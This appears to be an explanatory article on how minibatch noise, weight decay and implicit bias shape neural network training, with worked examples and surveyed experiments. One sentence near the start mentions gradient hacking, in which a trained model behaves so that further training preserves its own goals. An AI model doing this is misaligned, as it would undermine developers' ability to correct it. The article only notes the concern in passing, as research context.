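# Noise, regularisation and implicit bias as forces acting apart from the training objective

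## The training objective, the intended target and the other forces in an update

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. At each step, a computer measures the network's error on some examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that should reduce it. Other things move the parameters too. The examples are a random sample, so each step has sampling error. Engineers usually shrink the weights a little at every step, or add penalties and bonuses to the score that training improves, which are methods called regularisation. The structure of the network and of the training algorithm also makes some solutions easier to reach than others that fit the data equally well, an effect called implicit bias.

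Noise, regularisation and implicit bias can stall learning, but they can also keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. They also matter for AI safety because some researchers worry about gradient hacking, in which a trained model behaves so that further training preserves its own goals. Weight shrinkage would keep changing such a model's weights even when the error signal is zero.

### One update, term by term

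Write $\theta$ for the list of all parameters. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number, averaged over the training examples, that is high when the network performs badly. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

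Computing this gradient over all the data at every step takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) splits the minibatch gradient into the full gradient plus a random term, the gradient noise. This noise averages to zero over many draws, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

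The noise in an update is often larger than the full gradient. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) measured the ratio with the noise scale, which in its simple form is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise and the full gradient have the same squared length on average. The noise scale predicted, to within an order of magnitude, the largest useful batch size, which ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition on the ImageNet dataset to millions for agents playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also grew as the loss fell during training, so noise makes up more of each update late in training than early.

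In reinforcement learning (RL) the model learns from scores instead of correct answers. The network serves as a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions or words in a given situation or after a given prompt, and the computer samples from them. A reward function scores the result, and training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over the policy's own samples. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of that average by multiplying each sample's score, usually after subtracting a typical score, by the gradient of the sample's log-probability. Samples that scored well become more likely and the others less likely. Everything above applies to RL if the loss is minus the expected reward. Developers who train language models this way often keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving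 away from it. McCandlish and colleagues expected more noise in complex RL tasks than in other tasks, because the environment is itself random and because a single score is not enough to identify which action earned it.

With weight decay, the practice of shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step, the full update is a sum of three parts:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta P_t\nabla L(\theta_t)\;-\;\eta P_t\,\xi_t\;-\;\eta\lambda\theta_t$$

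The first part is the loss gradient, the second is the gradient noise $\xi_t$, and the third is the decay, whose strength is $\lambda$. The factor $P_t$ is the optimiser's rescaling. Plain SGD has none, so $P_t=1$. AdamW, a widely used optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by its recent typical size, so that parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. For simplicity, the formula omits the averaging over recent steps, called momentum. AdamW applies the decay outside this rescaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for training language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, for example, each step would then remove 0.003% of every weight, whether or not the data provide any information about that weight.

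### Where the other forces enter

The training objective is the task loss or expected reward, without added penalties or bonuses. A non-objective force is any systematic or random contribution to the updates that does not come from the gradient of that objective. These forces enter training at four points.

Some of these forces are extra terms in the loss. An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Two common additions in RL are an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across its choices, and a KL penalty, which penalises it for moving its output distribution away from the reference model's.

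Other forces are rules in the update itself that don't appear in the loss as written. AdamW, for example, applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss. Optimisers can also clip gradients by scaling down any that exceed a maximum length, and some RL algorithms clip by discarding the gradient from samples whose probability has already changed by more than a set ratio.

A third group of forces comes from taking finite, noisy steps, so no single line of code implements it. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) write the motion of the parameters as the sum of a push from the loss, a push from weight decay and an "entropic force" from noise and step size. They derive the entropic force from a modified loss.

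Finally, the map from parameters to functions affects what an update does. Suppose a network represents one number $w$ as the product of two parameters, $w=uv$. A small gradient step on $u$ and $v$ then changes $w$ by an amount proportional to $u^2+v^2$. When both are 0.1, $w$ changes a fiftieth as much as it would if it were itself a parameter, although the loss is the same function of $w$. The map is a force only in a loose sense, since it adds nothing to the update and only shapes the effect of the loss gradient. It is included here because its consequences are similar to those of the other forces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) groups explicit penalties on parameters with the implicit bias of the architecture, as two ways in which training comes to favour simple solutions.

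These boundaries depend partly on how the training procedure is written down. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that under plain SGD an L2 penalty of the right strength produces the same steps as weight decay, so the same movement can count as a term in the loss or as a rule in the update. Under Adam the two produce different steps. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, both penalises the parameters and adds noise to the gradient. Grosse (2022), in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, describes how Wei, Kakade and Ma separated these effects by averaging over several random masks at each step, which reduces the noise but leaves the penalty unchanged.

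One can also count a penalty as part of the objective. In Bayesian statistics, an L2 penalty expresses a prior belief that the weights follow a bell curve around zero. Someone with that belief should minimise the penalised loss, so the penalty doesn't work against their goal. Likewise, a developer may want an RL policy to stay near its reference model as an end in itself. But treating penalties as separate from the training objective makes it easier to see how much they reduce task performance.

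### Cancelling, opposing and redirecting

When a force moves the parameters by a small displacement $f$, a quantity $J$ that should increase changes, to first order, by the inner product $\nabla J\cdot f$. This is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The force helps if the inner product is positive and opposes improvement if it is negative. It cancels improvement if it is also equal in size and opposite in direction to the objective's own push, so that average movement stops. The force redirects training when it moves the parameters among solutions with equal training loss, in which case its inner product with the loss gradient is zero.

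Gradient noise has no effect on the expected loss to first order, but it does at second order. Any single draw of noise may point uphill or downhill, but its inner product with the gradient is zero on average. In the expansion that McCandlish and colleagues use, the expected loss after one SGD step contains a term $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H$ the curvature of the loss, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the single-example gradients and $B$ the batch size. This term is positive near a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in all directions. Smaller steps tolerate more noise because the increase in loss from noise shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the improvement from following the objective shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate.

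The optimiser may also rescale the gradient by multiplying each entry by a positive number. This can change the step's direction and slow the descent, but the step's inner product with the downhill direction stays positive. Rescaling alone therefore never opposes the training objective to first order, though it may well change which of several good solutions the parameters reach.

A force's effect has to be judged against both the training objective and the intended target, because the objective only stands in for what the designers want. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the "base objective", which in RL is generally the expected return, from the programmers' intended goal. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things collect the same reward, so a force that shifts the parameters from one policy to the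 other only redirects training as far as the objective is concerned. If the designers wanted an agent that finds doors of any colour, the same force helps or harms a great deal, depending on which policy it favours.

A force can also oppose the objective and help the target. *Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, trains a linear model with 200 inputs on only 300 noisy examples, in four software frameworks. Without decay, the training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3. The true weights would give a loss of about 0.5, so the model had memorised noise, and its loss on fresh data ended between 1.08 and 1.80. Weight decay kept the model from fitting the training data so closely, and the loss on fresh data ended between 0.75 and 1.04. This improved on a long run without decay, but stopping that run at its best point, after two or three passes through the data,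 did about as well.

Nobody can write down the gradient of what designers want, so the second test always relies on a substitute measurement. Loss on fresh data is a reasonable substitute in a regression problem, but a worse one in the maze if the fresh mazes also have red doors.

### A feature with one parameter

The contest between these forces is easiest to follow with one parameter $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$. Here $w^*=1$ is the value that the training objective favours, and the curvature $a$ measures how much the loss punishes missing it. One can think of $w$ as the strength of some feature that the network might learn. Let the decay be $\lambda=0.1$, the learning rate $\eta=0.01$ and the variance of the gradient noise 1. Plain SGD then gives

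$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\left[a(w_t-1)+\lambda w_t+\xi_t\right]$$

Averaging removes the noise. The average comes to rest where the objective's push $a(1-w)$ equals the decay's pull $\lambda w$, at

$$\bar w=\frac{a}{a+\lambda}$$

Below this point, decay only partly offsets the objective's pull on $w$, and at this point the two cancel. If $w$ starts above 1, both pull it down until it reaches 1.

For the spread, subtract the average. Each step multiplies the remaining deviation by $1-\eta(a+\lambda)$ and adds fresh noise of variance $\eta^2$. The variance stops changing at

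$$\mathrm{Var}(w)=\frac{\eta}{(a+\lambda)\,(2-\eta(a+\lambda))}\approx\frac{\eta}{2(a+\lambda)}$$

which is the one-dimensional case of the stationary spread that Mandt and colleagues derive, with the decay added to the curvature. The approximation is good to within about half a per cent here. It fails for large steps, as Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, stress: at a learning rate of 1 and $a=1$ the true variance is more than twice the approximate one.

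The following values assume Gaussian noise and compare a strongly rewarded feature with one that matters a hundred times less to the loss.

| | $a=1$ | $a=0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the first step from $w=0$ goes the right way | 84% | 50.4% |
| Average resting value (the objective favours 1) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Spread around it (standard deviation) | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Share of time with the wrong sign, once settled | practically none | about a third |
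| Share of the possible loss reduction achieved, on average | 99% | 13% |

The other forces barely affect the strong feature. They mostly remove the weak one, although the training objective favours the same value for both, and what remains is smaller than the noise. Decay harms the weak feature more than noise does. Without decay, the weak feature would settle around 1, with a wide spread of 0.71. Decay narrows the spread and moves the centre nearly to zero. A lower learning rate or a larger batch would narrow the spread further, but neither would move the centre back towards 1, since $\bar w$ depends only on $a$ and $\lambda$.

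When $a=0$ the objective is flat, so only the other forces change $w$. Decay shrinks $w$ towards zero. Noise alone makes it drift at random, and after 10,000 steps its typical distance from the start is 1.

*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied a model made of many such parameters side by side, each with its own curvature and noise, but without the decay. The model correctly predicted how momentum, rescaling and averaging would change the useful batch size when training real networks. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) uses the same model to compare optimisers under a fixed training budget. These results concern speed and loss, and do not test whether weak features in particular disappear.

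The equal-noise assumption is the most doubtful. Grosse points out that if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, SGD without decay has the same spread in every direction. This may well hold for a feature that is weak because it appears in only 1% of the examples, since the other 99% contribute neither signal nor noise to its gradient. In that case the weak feature's spread with decay is 0.02 instead of 0.21, while its average is still 0.09. Equal noise is more plausible in RL, because one score multiplies the gradient of every choice in a sample, so luck anywhere in the sample adds noise to all of them. Decay therefore determines what happens to weakly rewarded features under either assumption, but noise does so only where it comes from something other than the feature itself.

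The regression experiment in Dive into Deep Learning shows the same pattern in 200 dimensions. In about 54 of the 200 independent directions, the curvature was smaller than the decay strength. Decay cut the squared error of the weights in those directions from 0.79–1.83 to 0.30–0.36, but in all the other directions together only from about 0.55 to about 0.4. Decay helped in the weak directions because the least-squares weights there were mostly noise, which at worst was several times larger than the true signal. But the shrinkage factor depends only on the curvature and the decay strength, so decay would shrink a weakly rewarded feature that the designers wanted by the same fraction as sampling noise in a direction of equal curvature.

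## How minibatch noise and finite steps push parameters in a consistent direction

In the one-parameter model, noise spread $w$ out but did not move its average. That model has the same curvature and noise at every value of $w$. In a neural network, both vary with the parameters, so noise with zero mean can move the parameters steadily in one direction.

Suppose a step on one half of the training data multiplies a weight $w$ by 1.21, and a step on the other half multiplies it by 0.81. Full-batch training averages the two gradients, so each step multiplies $w$ by 1.01. Using one half at a time adds or subtracts a further 20% of $w$, and this noise averages to zero. But taking a step on each half in turn, in either order, multiplies $w$ by $1.21\times0.81=0.9801$, whereas two full-batch steps multiply it by 1.0201. Minibatch training thus shrinks the weight by about 1% per step, even though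 increasing it would improve the training objective. The difference between the two products is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 noise, which doesn't cancel because it is positive whether the noise is positive or negative.

### The modified loss

The general form of this effect comes from comparing real training with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, did this for full-batch gradient descent. Under gradient flow the parameters respond to every change in the gradient along the way, and after a time $\eta$ they have reached

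$$\theta-\eta\nabla L+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L+O(\eta^3)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A real step uses the gradient at its starting point throughout, so it lacks the third term. To make the flow end where the step ends, one has to add $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}H\nabla L$ to its velocity. This equals $-\tfrac{\eta}{4}\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, so gradient descent closely follows the flow on a modified loss, $L+\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$.

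Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the argument to minibatches. Let one epoch, a single pass through the data, consist of $m$ minibatches with losses $L_1,\dots,L_m$ and second-derivative matrices $H_1,\dots,H_m$. After the epoch the parameters are at

$$\theta_m=\theta_0-m\eta\nabla L+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}H_j\nabla L_k+O(m^3\eta^3)$$

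The double sum appears because earlier batches have already moved the parameters when batch $j$ has its turn. Every order of the batches has a reverse, so the average over all orders contains half of each term with $k\neq j$. Gradient flow over the same time contains these halves too, and also half of each term with $k=j$. SGD lacks only the response of each batch to its own step, and the corresponding modified loss is

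$$\tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k\|^2$$

The added penalty is a quarter of the learning rate times the mean squared minibatch gradient. It has two parts, one from the squared full gradient and one from the average squared gradient noise. The noise part is proportional to $\eta/B$, the learning rate divided by the batch size, and dominates when batches are small. For the weight that alternates between 1.21 and 0.81, the modified loss correctly predicts shrinkage of 1.0% per step.

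The derivation assumes that training uses each example once per epoch in random order, and it describes the average over those orders, not any single run. It also assumes that $m\eta$ is small enough for the third-order terms to be negligible, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the batch size was 32 and the best learning rate was 1/64, so $m\eta$ was about 24. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the push than to its size in a real network, though adding the penalty explicitly did raise the test accuracy of their image classifier.

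### Two weights and a noisy label

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and output $uv$ shows where the push leads. If the correct output is 1, all points on the curve $uv=1$ fit equally well, including $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(1,\,1)$. Barrett and Dherin studied this model without noise. The penalty is then proportional to the remaining loss, so it vanishes at a perfect fit and training stops where it first reaches the curve. In their runs, larger learning rates led to points with somewhat smaller weights, but the effect can be very small. For example, training from $(4,\,0)$ with a learning rate of 0.01 ends near $(4.01,\,0.25)$.

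Now let the label be $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random and changes at every step. With the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(uv-1-\varepsilon)^2$ and the error $e=uv-1-\varepsilon$, one SGD step is

$$u'=u-\eta e v,\qquad v'=v-\eta e u$$

Squaring and subtracting gives an exact result:

$$u'^2-v'^2=(1-\eta^2e^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

The change in the gap between $u^2$ and $v^2$ depends on the error only through its square, so labels that are too high and labels that are too low both shrink the gap, even though they push the output in opposite directions. The loss gradient keeps $uv$ close to 1. The weights start positive, and the only positive point on the curve $uv = 1$ with no gap is $(1,\,1)$.

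The modified loss gives the same rate of drift. Near a perfect fit, its penalty is $\tfrac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}(u^2+v^2)$, where $u^2+v^2$ is about 16 at $(4,\,0.25)$ and 2 at $(1,\,1)$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, an output error at $(4,\,0.25)$ shrinks by 16% per step, while the gap shrinks by 0.01% per step. After 50,000 steps, the weights are near $(1.02,\,0.98)$ on average, and each fluctuates by about 0.05.

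The average output hardly changes during this drift, but the standard deviation of its random fluctuations falls from 0.30 to 0.10, because a step changes $uv$ in proportion to $u^2+v^2$. For the same reason, the model at $(1,\,1)$ would learn anything new about eight times more slowly than at the start of the drift.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for networks of any architecture trained on squared error with noisy labels. Their result depends on the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over the training examples. Training is drawn to a perfect fit only if that fit is a local minimum of this average among the perfect fits. In the two-weight model the average is $u^2+v^2$. In a model that is linear in its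 parameters it is the same everywhere, so label noise produces no drift, as in the one-parameter model.

The drift can change what the network has learned when perfect fits to the training data differ on fresh data. Blanc and colleagues used SGD to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error went to zero with or without label noise, but error on fresh measurements stayed large without the noise. With it, that error also went to zero, though more slowly, over a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. They also trained two-layer networks to fit a curve through a few points. Without label noise, the networks kept bends that depended on their starting weights, and the curve in one run was about 5.2 long. With noise, it shortened to about 4.3.

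The proof by Blanc and colleagues covers only a tiny movement away from a given fit. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the drift over long distances. They showed that SGD, when started near a perfect fit, comes close to a stationary point of $L+\lambda R$, where $\lambda=\eta\sigma^2/B$. For small steps, $R$ is a quarter of the total curvature, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss. Because the guarantee covers stationary points, SGD may not reach the flattest fit available.

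Their proof also explains the push by the shape of the loss. Noise makes the parameters jitter around a point. If the loss curves more sharply on one side of that point, the restoring gradient is stronger there, so on average the parameters are pushed towards the flatter side. The strength of this push depends on the third derivative of the loss, which is zero for a quadratic loss such as the one-parameter model's.

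Fitting with noisy labels can also favour sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), Li, Wang and Arora study a linear model whose coefficients are each a difference of two squared parameters, $u_j^2-v_j^2$. The regulariser in their proof is a weighted sum of $u_j^2+v_j^2$. For a fixed coefficient, the smallest value of $u_j^2+v_j^2$ is the coefficient's absolute value, so minimising the regulariser penalises absolute values, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero.

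Few developers add noise to labels on purpose, so these theorems matter mainly if ordinary data have a similar effect. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example, one with its label slightly too high and one with its label slightly too low. They suggest that other data a model cannot fit exactly may have the same effect. Text seems a good candidate, since the same words can have several continuations. But when a model fits every example perfectly, all minibatch gradients are zero, so plain SGD that starts at such a fit stays there even if other perfect fits would be better, as Damian and colleagues note.

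### Broken symmetries and balanced gradients

To first order in the learning rate, the "entropic force" that Ziyin and colleagues describe is the push from this same penalty on squared minibatch gradients. They study how it acts on symmetries of the loss. Multiplying $u$ by any positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves $uv$ unchanged, so the loss has a continuous symmetry. Networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, have such a symmetry at every neuron, because scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones by the same factor doesn't change the output. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the entropic force breaks any continuous symmetry that changes the length of the parameter vector. Rotational symmetries can survive, and so do discrete symmetries such as swapping two neurons.

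Once the symmetry is broken, training settles where the gradients balance. In a deep ReLU network without weight decay, the mean squared minibatch gradient, summed over a layer's weights, becomes the same for every layer. In the two-weight model, the gradients are $ev$ for $u$ and $eu$ for $v$, so balance requires $u^2=v^2$ and again leads to $(1,\,1)$. Weight decay pushes towards equal squared weights. Where the two conditions differ, training with both settles between them.

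Solutions with balanced gradients are flat only under some conditions, so noise does not always lead to flat solutions. Ziyin and colleagues derive the total curvature at the balanced solution of a two-layer linear network trained on noisy labels. For a network that learns to copy two inputs to two outputs, the balanced solution is also the flattest if both outputs have equally noisy labels. If the noise variance is 100 times larger for one output than for the other, their formula gives a total curvature 2.3 times the minimum. The evidence is also mixed on whether flatter solutions perform better on fresh data.

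The theorems assume exact symmetries, which many networks have only approximately. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to reverse sequences, with 5% of the target symbols replaced at random. A higher learning rate made the transformer's updates fluctuate less, whereas it made a linear model's updates fluctuate more. We would expect this difference if noise moves networks towards regions of low noise, because the linear model has only one minimum and cannot move to another. However, the transformer result comes from a single small model trained on an artificial task.

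### Collapse onto simpler subnetworks

The weight that shrank although the objective favoured growth is a small example of what Chen and colleagues describe in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023). They study invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once inside. Zero is an invariant set for that weight, since any multiple of zero is zero. In a network, two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero can also stay at zero. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

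Chen and colleagues derive a sufficient condition under which such a set attracts nearby parameters. The condition compares the curvature of the loss around the set with the gradient noise, and more noise strengthens the attraction. With enough noise, SGD can collapse onto a set at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the training loss, such as $w=0$ in the example. Chen and colleagues also found attractive invariant sets in trained deep networks, and in a simplified linear model the collapse improved performance on new data.

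Collapse also shows why averages over runs can mislead. If each step uses one of the two halves of the data at random, instead of alternating between them, the average of $w$ over many runs grows by 1% per step. This growth comes from a few runs with very large weights. In a typical run, $w$ still shrinks by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004 of its initial size.

### Pushes that are not the gradient of a loss

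A modified loss cannot capture everything that noise does. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, prove that SGD minimises, on average, a potential that generally differs from the training loss. They attribute this to noise that is much stronger in some directions than in others. In deep networks, the covariance matrix of minibatch gradients can have a rank as low as 1% of its dimension. They also conclude that the most likely paths of SGD form closed loops, or limit cycles, instead of jittering around a resting point. Parameters that only moved downhill on a fixed loss could not keep returning to places they had left, so at least part of this motion does not follow the gradient of any fixed loss.

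Smith and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over batch orders to derive their modified loss. A step on batch 1 followed by a step on batch 2 adds the second-order term $\eta^2H_2\nabla L_1$, which in general is not the gradient of any function. Averaging it with the term from the reverse order gives the gradient $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(\nabla L_1\cdot\nabla L_2)$. In *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) keep the actual order and still obtain a modified loss, but this loss depends on the parameters from which the steps began. One of its terms favours parameters at which successive batches have gradients pointing the same way.

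### How noise changes the bias of Adam

AdamW's memory of past gradients adds a further push, as memory does in gradient descent with momentum. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, show that momentum adds its own penalty on the squared full gradient. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, this penalty is 18 times the finite-step penalty of plain gradient descent with equally large steps.

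Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how much weight the two averages give to older gradients. The mean age of the gradients in an average is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps, so the default values of 0.9 and 0.999 give mean ages of 9 and 999 steps.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculate the push that these old gradients cause. Without noise, it acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, with strength proportional to

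$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}$$

At the default settings this is $9-999=-990$. The negative sign means that Adam is biased toward steeper regions. This happens because Adam averages squared gradients over many past steps. When the path gets steeper, the denominator still includes older, smaller gradients, so the steps are too long. Likewise, the steps are too short when the path gets gentler.

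Minibatch noise adds a term that grows with the ratio of McCandlish and colleagues' noise scale to the batch size. Cattaneo and Shigida find that, for $\beta_1=0.9$, the effect of raising $\beta_2$ reverses at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. Raising $\beta_2$ pushes training towards flat regions when batches are much smaller than this, and further towards sharp regions, where small parameter changes can raise the loss considerably, when they are much larger. They therefore recommend the default settings for small batches and equal values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for large ones. Since the noise scale tends to grow during training, a fixed batch size could start above the threshold and end below it.

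The reversal appeared in a small transformer trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted, and again in a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model after one pass through about 25 billion tokens. Both experiments support the predicted direction. The exact threshold is less certain, because the derivation replaces each parameter's noise level with a single average and drops some terms.

### When the force redirects and when it opposes the objective

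If a model can fit every training example, all minibatch gradients are zero at a perfect fit, and the original and modified losses have the same global minima. The push from noise and finite steps then affects only which perfect fit training reaches. Label noise keeps pushing the parameters after training reaches a perfect fit, and this push slightly opposes the objective. In the two-weight model, it lowers the average output from 1 to 0.995. This raises the loss by about 1/400 of the increase caused by random jitter around that average.

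If no parameter setting fits all the examples, a minimum of the training loss may not be a minimum of the modified loss. The force can then move parameters uphill on the training loss until the loss gradient cancels it. This is more likely for language models, since no model can predict every next word with certainty.

Noise opposes a feature most strongly when different examples push its weight in opposite directions and the average gradient strengthens it only weakly. The opposition also depends on the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by ten turns the factors 1.21 and 0.81 into 1.021 and 0.981, whose product is slightly above 1, so the weight grows again, but by only 0.08% per step. A weight that had shrunk for 1,000 steps at the higher rate would need about 12,600 steps to return to its original size. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the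 opposition from noise but may leave too little time for a collapsed feature to recover.

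## Experiments on whether gradient noise changes what a network learns

A smaller batch adds gradient noise, but it also means more steps for the same amount of data, and usually a different learning rate. To isolate the effect of the noise, experimenters have to hold the number of steps and the learning rate constant, or remove the noise and try to reproduce its effect by other means.

### Training without noise

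In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, first with ordinary SGD and then without gradient noise, by computing each gradient on all 50,000 training images. Full-batch accuracy was far worse at first, so they changed the training procedure until accuracy recovered.

| Training | Passes through the data | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
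| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, similar settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also clipping long gradients | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and gradient clipping recovered 18 of the 20 lost percentage points of accuracy. With these changes, the training loss was about as low as with SGD, so most of the original gap came from slow and unstable optimisation. Geiping and colleagues recovered the last two points by adding an explicit penalty on minibatch gradients to the loss, computed on fixed blocks of 32 images. Doubling the learning rate without this penalty gave only 93.75% accuracy.

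These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random, which is another source of noise. For a fully deterministic test, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered versions of every image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

Randomness alone didn't help much either. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient changed the basic full-batch run's accuracy from 75% to 61% in one version and to 79% in another. SGD with the same batches in the same order in every epoch still reached 95.25%. The benefit seems to come from stepping on different small batches in turn, which also shrank the weight that was multiplied alternately by 1.21 and 0.81.

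The penalty in the full-batch runs was stronger than SGD's implicit penalty in the modified loss. The learning rate peaked at 0.8 instead of 0.1, which makes the coefficient eight times larger, and the smaller blocks increased the noise part further. So the experiment shows that a penalty can replace the noise, but not that SGD's own implicit penalty explains its accuracy. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the networks make the same predictions, since two classifiers that are each about 95.7% accurate can disagree on up to 8.6% of the images.

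Too much noise can hurt test performance. In *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, Gomez-Uribe (2022) trained a similar classifier on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The results depended mostly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. As this ratio increased, the training loss only got worse, while test performance first improved and then declined. Noise worked against the training objective but, up to a point, helped on new data, as weight decay did in the regression example.

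### When the network sees each example once

The classifiers in these experiments saw every image hundreds of times. Language-model pretraining often uses each text only once, so the model has much less opportunity to memorise it. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared noise levels in both settings. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and they trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the web text collection C4. For the repeated-data runs, they used only 50,000 of the images and about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text. They also trained a classifier on ImageNet, but with ten passes over randomly altered images, which only approximates a single pass.

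When training repeated data, low-noise runs improved faster at first but plateaued at a higher test loss than high-noise runs. In a single pass over the data, low-noise runs stayed ahead throughout.

This comparison is at equal numbers of steps, so a run with batches of 512 had used eight times as much data as one with batches of 64. When Vyas and colleagues counted examples instead of steps on CIFAR-5m, larger batches did worse. Small batches therefore save computation, but noise brought no additional benefit. This was not obvious in advance, because regularisation can help even when a network never sees an example twice and so has no training set to overfit. A little weight decay, for example, lowered the test loss in a single pass through CIFAR-5m.

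Noise could have raised the loss in two ways. It might have led the network to a different and worse solution, or it might have kept the network on the same course but added jitter and slowed its progress. Vyas and colleagues propose the second explanation and call it the "golden path" hypothesis, where the golden path is the course noiseless gradient descent would take.

The hypothesis has been proved for a quadratic loss with constant noise. In that case, the average position of SGD equals the position of gradient descent at every step, and the noise only raises the expected loss. But noise causes no systematic drift when the loss is quadratic, so the proof doesn't settle whether the hypothesis holds for neural networks.

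They tested the hypothesis on networks by changing the noise during training. In one run, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the total, and then switched to batches of 512. The loss fell sharply, and its curve then nearly matched that of a model trained with batches of 512 throughout, shifted to the right. The noisier model had fallen behind but went on to improve in the same way. On CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without a shift. Switching from low to high noise quickly raised the loss, which then followed the high-noise curve.

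### The test in function space

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions. Vyas and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to each possible answer, using the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

The distance between two networks' predictions is 0 when they assign identical probabilities and 1 when no answer gets a nonzero probability from both. Two networks trained with the same noise level still differ if they start from different random weights, so Vyas and colleagues used the average distance on test data between two such low-noise networks as the baseline.

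The distance between a high-noise network and a low-noise network with the same loss was greater than the baseline. Soon after the switch to larger batches, it fell to almost exactly the baseline. This happened with both GPT-2-small and the CIFAR-5m classifier. On CIFAR-5m, it also happened when all runs started from the same weights.

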